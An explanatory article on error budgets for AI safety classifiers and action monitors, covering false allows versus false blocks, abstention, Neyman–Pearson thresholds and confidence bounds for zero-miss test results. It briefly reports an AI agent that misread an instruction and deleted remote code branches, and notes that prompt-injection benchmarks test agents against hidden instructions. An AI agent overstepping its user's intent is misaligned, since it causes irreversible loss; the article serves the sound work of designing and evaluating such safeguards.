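# Asymmetric error budgets for safety classifiers and the behavior they reward

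## What is an asymmetric error budget for a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model or rule that judges whether a request to an AI system, a response from it, or an action it proposes is harmful enough to stop. It can make a false allow, which lets a harmful case through, or a false block, which stops a harmless one. An asymmetric error budget sets a far lower limit on one of these errors than on the other. For example, a company might require that a classifier let through none of the harmful requests in a test set, while accepting that it refuses or refers up to 5% of requests.

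These classifiers work beside the main model. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with Nvidia, describes two usual positions. An input classifier reads the user's request and can stop it before the main model uses any computing power on it. An output classifier reads the answer, which helps when an innocent-looking request produces something harmful. Some products use only one. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, also tests whether classifiers can judge the reasoning between request and answer.

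AI agents run commands and call other software, and a classifier often checks these actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such classifier in the company's coding agent. It checks shell commands, web fetches and similar actions in place of a person who would otherwise click "approve". In one past incident the company logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

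Many classifiers produce a score, and their makers choose a threshold above which the classifier acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also stops more harmless ones. Each threshold produces a pair of error rates, called the classifier's operating point.

### The outcomes and their rates

A classifier with two answers has four possible outcomes.

| | Allow | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful case | False allow | Correct block |
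| Harmless case | Correct allow | False block |

The false-allow rate is the share of harmful cases that the classifier allows. Research papers usually call it the false negative rate or miss rate. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches. The false-block rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier blocks. Its usual name is the false positive rate, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that the classifier allows.

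Other useful quantities combine the two rows. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. The flag rate is the share of all cases the classifier acts on, rightly or wrongly. Precision is the share of blocked cases that are harmful.

Suppose a test corpus, a fixed set of labelled cases, holds 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests. A classifier blocks 97 of the harmful requests and 40 of the harmless ones. Its false-allow rate is 3/100, or 3%, and its false-block rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. The base rate is 100/1,100, about 9.1%. The flag rate is 137/1,100, about 12.5%, and precision is 97/137, about 71%. Suppose the makers then lower the threshold until no harmful request gets through, and false blocks rise to 150. The new operating point is 0% false allows and 15% false blocks. The flag rate rises to 22.7% and precision falls to 40%.

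Deployed systems show the same trade-off. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and false allows on 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. A quick first check, instructed to favor blocking, blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and allowed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the actions it flagged cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised false allows to 17%.

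The base rate varies widely between test sets. In the ones that Artificial Analysis used, roughly 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 200 of the 450 prompts in XSTest are unsafe. Changing the mix of harmful and harmless cases can greatly change precision, but it doesn't affect the false-allow and false-block rates as long as the kinds of cases stay the same. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier with 3% false allows and 4% false blocks would mostly block harmless requests, and only about 2.4% of the requests it blocked would be harmful.

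Some classifiers have a third answer. They can abstain, which means handing the case on, perhaps to a person or to a weaker model. That makes six outcomes. Medicine has long had the same table for inconclusive tests, which *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* credits to Simel and colleagues, and Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, applies it to classifiers. Here it is for an invented three-answer classifier on the same corpus:

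| | Allow | Block | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 0 (false allows) | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 940 | 20 (false blocks) | 40 | 1,000 |

The false-allow rate is 0% and the false-block rate is 2%. The abstention rate, which is abstentions divided by all cases, is 48/1,100, or about 4.4%. By row, it is 8% for harmful cases and 4% for harmless ones.

These figures include abstentions in the denominator, so the rates in each row add up to 100%. Guan instead divides errors only by the cases the classifier decided, which makes the false-block rate 20/960, or 2.1%. The difference is small here, but if a classifier abstained on 600 out of 1,000 harmless cases and wrongly blocked 20, its false-block rate would be 2% by the first method and 5% by Guan's. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a stricter medical convention, "intention to diagnose", which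 counts every inconclusive result as an error. By that rule, the classifier in the table has an 8% false-allow rate and a 6% false-block rate.

A classifier's ranking can depend on whether an intermediate label counts as unsafe. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 classifiers, including Qwen Guard, which can label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". When "controversial" counted as unsafe, Qwen Guard caught about 84% of harmful texts and ranked first. When it counted as safe, Qwen Guard caught only about 47% and ranked tenth, but its precision was much better (89% against 69%). Similarly, *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) grades an agent's actions by level of concern, and its false positive rate includes harmless actions that the classifier only flagged, although only the top level stops an action from running.

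Work on abstention often reports selective risk instead, which is the error rate among the cases the system decided. *CorrectGuard* (2026), for instance, uses a second model to estimate whether a classifier's verdict is correct, and accepts only the verdicts that look reliable. For one classifier, about 36% of verdicts could go unreviewed at a selective risk of 10%. This figure is useful for planning a review team's workload but less useful for an asymmetric budget, because the errors could all be false blocks or all be false allows.

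### Why makers treat the errors unequally

The error budget is asymmetric mainly because some harms are irreversible. Someone who obtains a working protocol for a biological weapon keeps it, whatever the company does afterwards, while someone who is refused an answer to a harmless biology question loses some time and can rephrase it or look elsewhere.

Designers of much more modest filters reason the same way. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) presents a filter that looks for passwords and confidential data in the prompts that programmers send to coding agents. If the filter times out or returns something unreadable, it blocks the prompt, because a leak can't be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer. GitHub Next's *Canary*, which screens untrusted material before an agent reads it, also blocks when its component models don't agree. GitHub Next notes that someone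 can still quarantine or review a blocked item, whereas an item allowed by mistake may reach a much more capable system.

How much harm a false block does depends largely on what happens next. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another route, so Anthropic estimates that a false block typically leads to a single retry. If each false block ended the session, even a 0.4% false-block rate would be a serious problem in long tasks. Interruptions can also reduce safety. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) warn in *SAFETY SENTRY* that routine alerts train people to approve the important ones without scrutiny.

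Which error matters more depends on the application. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools should lean towards allowing, since a few misses there are tolerable and refusals frustrate legitimate users, while clinical tools and child safety should lean towards blocking. The case for a near-zero limit on false allows is therefore strongest for severe, irreversible harms, and does not necessarily apply to everything else a classifier might filter, such as profanity.

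### Three common forms of budget

One way to write the budget is as a single cost ratio. The makers decide how many false blocks are as bad as one false allow, then prefer the classifier with the lowest weighted total of errors. In the two-answer example, at a ratio of 20 to 1, the looser threshold totals 3 × 20 + 40 = 100 and the stricter one totals 150, so the looser one is better. At 50 to 1, the looser threshold totals 190 and the stricter one still totals 150, so the stricter one is better. The preference changes at a ratio of about 37. Once the ratio is known, decision theory gives an exact formula for the best threshold.

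It is hard to know how much weight to give each kind of error. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the example of disease screening, where some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify precisely. If the classifier can abstain, abstention needs a weight too, and Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that its natural units may differ from those of the errors. A safety team would have to weigh minutes of a reviewer's time against a small chance of a catastrophe.

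A second form fixes one error rate and makes the other as low as possible, without assigning weights to the two errors. The makers might allow 1% false blocks, say, and look for the classifier with the fewest false allows. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts this approach with the weighted one and calls it the Neyman–Pearson paradigm, after two statisticians who treated hypothesis tests in the same way. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a safety classifier built under an explicit limit on false blocks. In testing, the classifier blocked 1 of 238 harmless cases and missed 6 of 369 harmful ones. Makers can also fix the false-allow rate and minimize false blocks.

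The third form requires zero false allows and caps abstentions. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a cap when nobody can quantify how bad an abstention is but the capacity to process abstentions is limited. For example, a team of reviewers may be able to read only 500 referred cases a day.

Unlike the abstention caps in the older literature, this safety budget doesn't count false blocks. In the version that Guan attributes to Pietraszek, the classifier must minimize the combined cost of both errors while staying under the cap, and Guan's own version minimizes both error rates. The safety budget replaces that objective with a requirement on false allows alone.

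### The block-everything loophole

A system with three answers might have the budget "zero false allows, at most 5% abstentions." The same 1,100 cases can test several very different classifiers against this budget.

| Classifier | False allows | False blocks | Abstentions | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-answer classifier above | 0 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 | 48 of 1,100 | Yes |
| The same, with every abstention changed to a block | 0 of 100 | 60 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,100 | Yes |
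| Blocks everything | 0 of 100 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,100 | Yes |
| Abstains on everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 | 1,100 of 1,100 | No |

A classifier that blocks everything meets the budget, because it never allows a case and never abstains, but no company would ship it. The more realistic worry is the classifier whose abstentions have all become blocks. It blocks three times as many harmless requests, yet it scores better on the one quantity that the budget caps. A team with a 6% abstention rate could also meet the budget by turning abstentions into blocks, without making the classifier any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

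Published metrics can have similar gaps. The guard that Chen and colleagues built answers "execute", "ask" or "refuse" to each action an agent proposes. They measure how often it asks about actions it should execute and how often it executes actions it should ask about, and they mark settings that hold one of these rates to about 5% or less. A guard that refused every action would score zero on both rates and refuse every harmful action, so it would meet any budget based only on those three measures. Chen and colleagues also report overall accuracy, which would reveal the problem, because such a guard would be right about 28% of the time on their test set.

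Park and colleagues decided in advance that their filter had to block or refer more than 90% of sensitive prompts, and that they had to show it wrongly blocked fewer than 5% of harmless ones. It blocked or referred 355 of 368 sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless ones, with a statistical upper bound of 4.8%. A filter that blocked everything would fail this test, but one that sent every prompt to human review would pass, because a referral counts as a success on a sensitive prompt and does not count as a wrong block on a harmless one. A budget therefore has to limit both blocks and referrals of harmless prompts.

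Even a careful statistical procedure can lead a classifier to block everything. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested 23 models as judges of 132 instructions to an agent, 35 of them harmful, and set each judge's threshold to guarantee a false-allow rate of at most 5%. At that threshold, every judge blocked everything. Much of this comes from the small sample, since half of the 35 harmful cases is too few to support a 5% guarantee at any less strict threshold. With a 10% limit, one judge missed 1% of harmful instructions but still blocked 78% of harmless ones. Ray recommends setting a target for both errors, such as at most 5% false allows and at most 10% false blocks.

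In a system that can only allow or block, the makers can count only refusals as abstentions, so the same budget's cap applies to blocks. A classifier that blocks everything therefore fails. If the cap means 5% of harmless requests, both thresholds from the two-answer example also fail, because the looser one lets three harmful requests through and the stricter one refuses 15% of harmless requests. No threshold looser than the stricter one reaches zero false allows, so no threshold for that classifier meets the budget, and the makers need a better classifier.

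Even then, they have to say what the 5% is a share of. If it is a share of all requests in the corpus, the classifier may refuse only 55 of the 1,100, so even a perfect classifier would fail because it would refuse all 100 harmful ones. In real traffic with one harmful request per 1,000, the same cap would leave room to refuse about 4.9% of harmless requests as well as every harmful one.

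## What decision rule follows from such a budget?

### From costs to a threshold

If the makers can put a cost on each error, they can find the best decision for a single request by comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, C_FA the cost of a false allow and C_FB the cost of a false block. Allowing the request costs p × C_FA on average, because it does damage only if the request is harmful. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FB on average. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FB < p × C_FA, which rearranges to

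p > C_FB / (C_FB + C_FA).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version of the rule in which correct decisions can also have costs. Under this rule, the best decision may go against the more likely answer. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer would.

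The threshold for blocking depends only on how bad a false allow is relative to a false block. If a false allow is R times as bad, the threshold is a 1/(1 + R) probability of harm. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a ratio of 10 to 1 for alerts about possible network intrusions, so an analyst should investigate any alert with at least a 9.1% chance of being a real attack. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) reaches the same formula for deciding whether a factory process is good enough to approve.

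As R grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero, but it reaches zero only if R is infinite. Requiring zero false allows, however many false blocks result, therefore means treating a false allow as infinitely worse than a false block. The classifier must then block every request that has any chance of being harmful.

A large but finite ratio can make blocking the default even when harm is rare. Suppose a false allow is as bad as a million false blocks, and 1 request in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier should then block any request whose probability of harm is above about one in a million. Before the classifier examines a request, the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000, ten times the threshold. The classifier should therefore allow a request only if its content makes harm at least ten times less likely than average. How many harmless requests pass that test depends on how well the classifier can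 distinguish them from harmful ones.

The cost rule also requires p to be an accurate probability for real traffic, and test sets often contain a much larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does. Elkan gives a correction that, in odds form, multiplies the odds of harm by the base-rate odds in real traffic and divides by the base-rate odds in the test set. In a test set with 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the base-rate odds are 1 to 10. If the odds in real traffic are 1 to 999, a request with a 50% probability of being harmful in the test set has only about a 1% probability in real traffic. The correction assumes that the kinds of harmful and harmless requests stay the same and only their proportions change.

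At very high cost ratios, the probabilities are also hard to check. A team would have to label several million requests rated at one in a million to find out whether roughly that share of them is harmful.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Makers who set a limit on an error rate need neither the costs nor the base rate. Neyman and Pearson (1933) worked out the mathematics for this case in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. A test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one, and they compared the problem to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger to the community, and they left that judgment to the investigator. They showed how to find the test that makes one error as rare as possible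 once the investigator has fixed the rate of the other.

The decision rule uses a request's likelihood ratio, which is how common such requests are among harmful requests divided by how common they are among harmless ones. A ratio of 5 means that such requests are five times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for a given false-allow rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks allows requests whose likelihood ratio is below some constant k and blocks the rest. The limit on false allows determines k.

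For the proof, let A be the set of requests that this rule allows, and let B be any other set that includes the same share of harmful requests. Removing the requests that A and B share leaves equal shares of harmful requests in each. Every request that is only in A has a likelihood ratio below k, while every request that is only in B has a ratio of k or more. The remainder of A therefore contains at least as large a share of the harmless requests as the remainder of B. So no other rule can block fewer harmless requests without allowing more harmful ones.

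The lemma covers every budget for a classifier that can only allow or block:

- If the makers fix the false-allow rate, they set k so that exactly the permitted share of harmful requests falls below it.
- If they fix the false-block rate instead, they set k so that exactly the permitted share of harmless requests falls above it.
- If they use a cost ratio, the threshold on p becomes a threshold on the likelihood ratio. With a base rate b, it is (C_FB / C_FA) × (1 − b) / b.
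- If they require zero false allows, k has to be so low that no harmful request at all falls below it.

All these budgets therefore lead to the same kind of rule and differ only in the threshold. For the two fixed-rate budgets, the classifier's probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank requests in the right order. This is useful because some classifiers rank well but give poor probabilities. Elkan describes this pattern in naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

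A worse ranking leads to more errors under the same limit. Neyman and Pearson give the example of testing whether the spread of a measurement has increased, using five observations and a 1% limit on false alarms. When the true standard deviation had doubled, the best test missed the change 42% of the time. A test based on the sample variance, which doesn't use the known mean, missed it 49% of the time.

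The limit applies to harmful requests on average, so the lemma's optimal rule meets it while letting through the harmful requests that look most like harmless ones. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, found this pattern in a safety check for gallbladder surgery. The check uses video of the operation to confirm that the anatomy is clearly exposed before the surgeon applies the first clip. Panels of three experts judged each video. With a threshold meant to hold false confirmations to 10% on average, the check wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 videos (21%) on which one expert had disagreed with the other two. Xiang and colleagues used the lemma to prove that, under their model of how panels vote and at a fixed average rate of false confirmations, the rule that confirms the most good videos also wrongly confirms the most disputed ones.

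They then set separate limits for disputed videos and several other groups. Wrong confirmations of disputed videos fell to 2 of 39, but the share of good videos that the check confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%. For a safety classifier, the disputed cases would be requests that are harmful but easy to mistake for ordinary work, and a limit on the average error rate does little to prevent errors on them.

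### A worked example

Suppose a classifier scores requests so that harmless ones follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful ones follow N(3,1). This is a good classifier by common measures. A random harmful request outscores a random harmless one about 98% of the time, and a threshold halfway between the means allows only 6.7% of harmful requests and blocks only 6.7% of harmless ones.

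The likelihood ratio for a score s is e^(3s − 4.5). It increases with s, so the lemma's rule is to block every request above some score.

Now suppose the limit on false allows is 0.1%. In a normal distribution, 0.1% of cases lie more than 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold has to be 3 − 3.09 = −0.09, slightly below the average harmless score. The classifier must then act on the 53.6% of harmless requests that score above the threshold. By the lemma, no other rule based on the same score can meet the limit while acting on fewer harmless requests. In practice the makers also need a margin, because a threshold that meets the limit on a finite sample can let through too many harmful requests in real traffic.

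The table shows the share of harmless requests that the classifier must act on at several limits, with the harmful scores centered first on 3 and then on 5.

| Limit on false allows | Harmful scores N(3,1) | Harmful scores N(5,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 53.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.01% | 76.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.001% | 89.7% | 23.1% |
| 0.0001% | 96.0% | 40.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If the makers of the weaker classifier limited false blocks to 5% instead, it would allow 8.8% of harmful requests. To reduce both errors at once, they have to build a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests better, which moves the two curves further apart. In the 0.1% row, moving the harmful mean from 3 to 5 cuts the share of harmless requests affected from 53.6% to 2.8%.

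The earlier case, with a million-to-one cost ratio and 1 harmful request in 100,000, is less strict than the 0.1% limit. With harmful scores centered on 3, the cost rule sets the threshold at about 0.73, which blocks 23% of harmless requests and still allows 1.2% of harmful ones.

The bottom row of the table is the same for both classifiers. A normal distribution has no lower end, so some harmful requests will score below any threshold, and the only way to miss none of them is to block everything. Better separation doesn't change this, although it means far fewer harmless requests are blocked when the limit is very small but above zero. A classifier can miss no harmful requests and still allow something only if some harmless requests get scores that no harmful request could get.

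A fixed test corpus is different because it has a lowest-scoring harmful case, and any threshold below that case gives zero false allows on the corpus. If 100 harmful requests come from N(3,1), the lowest score is about 0.5 on average, and a threshold there blocks 31% of harmless requests. With 1,000 harmful requests, the lowest score averages about −0.24, and the threshold blocks 60%. With 10,000, it blocks 80%. A target of zero misses therefore becomes stricter as testers add harmful cases, even though its wording stays the same.

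### Adding abstention

If the classifier can abstain, there is a third expected loss to compare. Chow showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) that the best rule is to abstain whenever the better of the two firm decisions has a higher expected loss than abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes with equally bad errors. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c, the classifier should abstain when p lies between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2, it makes a firm decision only when it is more than 80% sure. If c is above 0.5, it should never abstain, because the better firm decision has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

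Because a safety classifier's errors have different costs, the two thresholds are no longer symmetrical. If C_AB is the cost of an abstention, the classifier should allow a request when p is below C_AB / C_FA, block it when p is above 1 − C_AB / C_FB, and abstain in between. When false allows have a very high cost, abstention is worthwhile only if it costs less than a false block.

Suppose again that a false allow is as bad as a million false blocks, and that an abstention is a fifth as bad as a false block. The classifier should allow a request only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 5 million, block it only if the chance is above 80%, and abstain in between. Without the option to abstain, it would block any request with a chance of harm above 1 in a million. With 1 harmful request in 100,000 and harmful scores centered on 3, the classifier would abstain on 42% of harmless requests and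 99.5% of harmful ones, and would block almost nothing. Even when false allows are extremely bad, then, they don't justify many outright blocks if a less harmful alternative is available. The calculation assumes that each abstention is equally bad however many there are, which is unrealistic if people have to review 42% of all traffic.

Another approach sets no penalty for abstaining. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) call it "selective classification" when a classifier may decline to decide. They study how much coverage, the share of cases decided, a classifier must give up to make fewer errors on the cases it still decides. Their main results are for "noise-free" problems, which Franc and colleagues describe as ones where a perfect strategy exists, with no errors among the decided cases. The two bell curves don't meet this condition,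 since every score can come from either kind of request.

Franc and colleagues also prove that in three versions of the problem, the classifier should abstain on the cases with the highest expected loss, and only the cut-off differs. The makers can set a penalty for each abstention, as Chow did; limit the error among decided cases and maximize coverage; or require a minimum coverage and minimize the error. A cap on abstentions and a penalty for them are therefore interchangeable in principle.

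When harm is rare, selective risk can be low even if a classifier allows every harmful request. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a classifier that allows everything has full coverage and a selective risk of only 0.1%. Developers can fix this by weighting false allows heavily in the error measure or by limiting each kind of error separately.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, cap each error rate separately and look for the rule with the fewest abstentions. They prove that the best rule uses two thresholds on the likelihood ratio, allowing cases below the lower one, blocking those above the upper one and abstaining between them. In an example with two bell curves and a 10% limit on each error, the best rule abstains on 19.4% of cases when the means are 2 apart and on none when they are 3 apart.

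Much stricter limits can force the classifier to abstain on more than half of requests. In the worked example with means 3 apart, if false allows and false blocks are each limited to 0.1%, the lower threshold is −0.09, as before, and the upper one is 3.09. Of the harmless requests, 46.4% score low enough to allow and 0.1% score high enough to block. The classifier must abstain on the other 53.5%, which fall in between. Because the curves are symmetrical, it must also abstain on 53.5% of harmful requests. These percentages are shares of all requests of each kind. Rava and Gang, like Guan, divide by the decided cases instead, which is stricter here because so few cases are decided. By their method, the abstention rate would be about 65%.

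Suppose instead that the budget permits 0.1% false allows and caps abstentions at 5%, with no limit on false blocks. The limit on false allows still fixes the lower threshold, so the classifier must still block or abstain on 53.6% of harmless requests. It can abstain on only about 5% of harmless requests, so it must block the other 48.6%. It should abstain on requests just above the lower threshold, because they are the least likely to be harmful among those it can't allow.

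In both versions, false blocks and abstentions on harmless requests add up to 53.6%. The makers can choose how to divide this total between blocks and abstentions, but the total depends only on the limit on false allows and on how well the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A budget that limits only false allows and abstentions can therefore look strict and still let a classifier refuse almost half of all harmless requests.

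With harmful scores centered on 5, the three limits no longer conflict. The classifier has to act on only 2.8% of harmless requests, so it could abstain on all of those and stay below the 5% cap. It could also meet all three limits with 0.1% false allows, 0.1% false blocks and abstentions on 2.7% of requests. The means must be about 4.7 apart for all three limits to be compatible, and about 6.2 apart for the classifier to meet both 0.1% limits without abstaining.

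### The implied price of a limit

Makers who limit an error rate don't have to state how much weight they give that error, but the limit implies a weight. In optimization, this weight is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the quantity being minimized would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. In their proof, Neyman and Pearson used a multiplier, k, to combine the two error probabilities into a single expression, then chose its value so that the solution would meet the limit.

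For a cap on false allows, the multiplier is 1/k, which is how many times more common a score at the threshold is among harmless requests than among harmful ones. In the example with means 3 apart, the multiplier is 12 at a limit of 1%, 118 at 0.1%, and 778 at 0.01%. Tightening the limit from 0.10% to 0.09% would therefore add about 1.2 percentage points to the false-block rate. As the limit approaches zero, the multiplier grows without bound, which again gives an infinite cost ratio.

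In *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, Tian and Feng (2021) use this connection to find classifiers that meet error limits. They turn each limit into an added penalty on that type of error, find the rule with the lowest total penalty, and adjust the added penalties until the limits hold. These penalties apply to error rates, so they divide by how common each class is to get the penalty for a single error. The 118 also compares error rates, so if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, we have to multiply it by 999 to compare individual errors. A 0.1% limit on false allows then treats one false allow as equal to about 118,000 false blocks. If only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the same limit implies a ratio of about 11.8 million.

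Tian and Feng also show that when several error limits are incompatible, a search for error weights that would meet them all makes the weights rise without end. For example, with only two answers and means 3 apart, no threshold gives both 0.1% false allows and 5% false blocks, so no choice of weights can meet both limits.

The cap on abstentions also leads to false blocks. In the version that blocks 48.6% of harmless requests, each additional abstention on a harmless request prevents one false block, so raising the cap is worthwhile as long as an abstention does less harm than a false block.

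Developers can use these ratios to check whether a limit matches what they believe about the harm. Suppose the means are 3 apart, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a team thinks a false allow is as bad as 10,000 false blocks. A 0.1% limit on false allows would be too strict for that team, since it implies a ratio of 118,000. The team's own ratio puts the threshold at 0.73, where the classifier allows 1.2% of harmful requests instead of 0.1% and blocks 23% of harmless ones instead of 53.6%. A team screening for help with biological weapons might consider 118,000 too low and choose a stricter limit.

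## What does a score of zero false allows prove?

A limit on false allows applies to every harmful request a classifier will ever receive, but its makers can check it only on a test corpus. If the classifier catches every harmful case there, the usual margin of error doesn't show how uncertain the result is. The textbook formula multiplies the share of failures by the share of successes, so a perfect score has a margin of zero whether the corpus holds ten cases or ten thousand. In the child-safety results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one AI model, a score of 99.88% has a margin of 0.15 points, while scores of 100% have no margin.

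### The rule of three

A better method works backwards from the clean result. If a classifier misses a share p of harmful requests, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a classifier misses none of n harmful cases, the upper 95% confidence bound on its true miss rate is about 3/n. At any higher miss rate, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Zero misses in 100 cases are therefore consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, zero in 300 with up to about 1%, and zero in 3,000 with up to about 0.1%.

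Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in a series of operations. They gave it for samples larger than 30, because 3/n is much too high when there are very few cases. For example, Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026), in *Veritas-RPM*, tested a filter for false alarms from patients' home monitors. The filter made no errors in two categories, which had only two and three cases. The exact formula allows failure rates of up to 78% and 63% for these categories, whereas 3/n would give 150% and 100%.

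Even a low bound on the false-allow rate can mean many false allows in a large service. If a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, zero false allows on 100 harmful test cases are consistent with about 30 false allows a day. Zero on 3,000 test cases are consistent with one a day. To verify a 0.01% limit, a team would need to test about 30,000 harmful cases without a false allow.

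Zero misses is not a special case in this calculation. A classifier that misses 1 of 473 cases has the same 1% upper bound on its miss rate as one that misses none of 299.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether attackers can trick AI agents that manage computer networks by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. With a policy gate checking the agents' actions, the paper reports zero unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, with an upper bound of 1.58%. The rule of three gives 1.25%. The paper's bound is higher mostly because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error above the bound instead of 5%.

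The upper bound is not an estimate of the miss rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later decisions. Suppose one classifier misses none of 100 cases and another misses 10 of 1,000. Their upper bounds are about 3% and 1.7%, so a team that treated the bounds as estimates would prefer the second classifier, mainly because it had a longer test. A Bayesian estimate that initially treats all miss rates as equally likely puts both at about 1%. When there are no misses to learn from, the starting assumption matters, and another common "neutral" one, the Jeffreys prior, halves the first classifier's estimate to 0.5%. The paper recommends basing the starting assumption on what the team already knows about likely miss rates.

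### Passing by luck

A classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of scoring zero false allows on a corpus of 100 harmful requests. If its makers try five versions that each miss 1%, and the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores zero is about 90% (1 − 0.63^5), even though no version is better than the others.

| Harmful cases in the corpus | Chance that one version missing 1% passes | Chance that at least one of five such versions passes | Chance that one version missing 0.1% passes |
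|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 5% |

Real versions of a classifier tend to fail on the same cases, so with 100 cases the chance that at least one of five versions has zero false allows is between 37% and 90%. Still, a small corpus and repeated attempts both make the target easier to meet, even if nobody fits the classifier to the corpus.

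A team can allow for this by holding each version to a stricter standard. With five versions, it can replace the 5% in the formula with 1%, which raises the bound for 100 cases from about 3% to 4.5%. It has to count every version it tried, including those it abandoned. It can also test the chosen version once on new cases.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) reports that a filter on coding agents' actions first blocked 124 of 132 attacks, then blocked all 132 after its makers added five rules. The paper's confidence interval for the perfect score allows a miss rate of up to 2.8%, but that interval is valid only for attacks the makers hadn't seen, and they added the rules after seeing the results. The earlier score, with 6% missed, is a better guide to how the filter would handle new attacks.

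*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of whole AI models, counting harmful answers instead of false allows. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

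Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change a team's mind. Suppose a team thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the team is deciding between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the probability of the higher rate only to 44%. The number of prompts a team needs also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the team needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers when the higher rate is 1%, and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

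All these calculations treat the test cases as independent, but many corpora contain families of similar prompts. If a corpus consists of ten requests, each worded in ten ways, and the classifier always treats the rewordings alike, then its 100 cases provide only as much evidence as ten. Even with zero false allows, the miss rate could be as high as 26%. When prompts within a family are less strongly correlated, Kaur gives a standard approximation, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones.

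### The hardest case sets the threshold

The rule of three still holds when makers reach zero misses by setting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring harmful test case, as long as they adjust nothing else. The miss rate at that threshold exceeds p only if none of the n cases falls among the lowest-scoring share p of harmful requests, and the chance of that is again (1 − p)^n. But the zero is no longer evidence that the classifier is good, because any classifier can reach it this way. The important measure is how many harmless requests the classifier blocks at that threshold, and this depends on the single harmful case that set the threshold.

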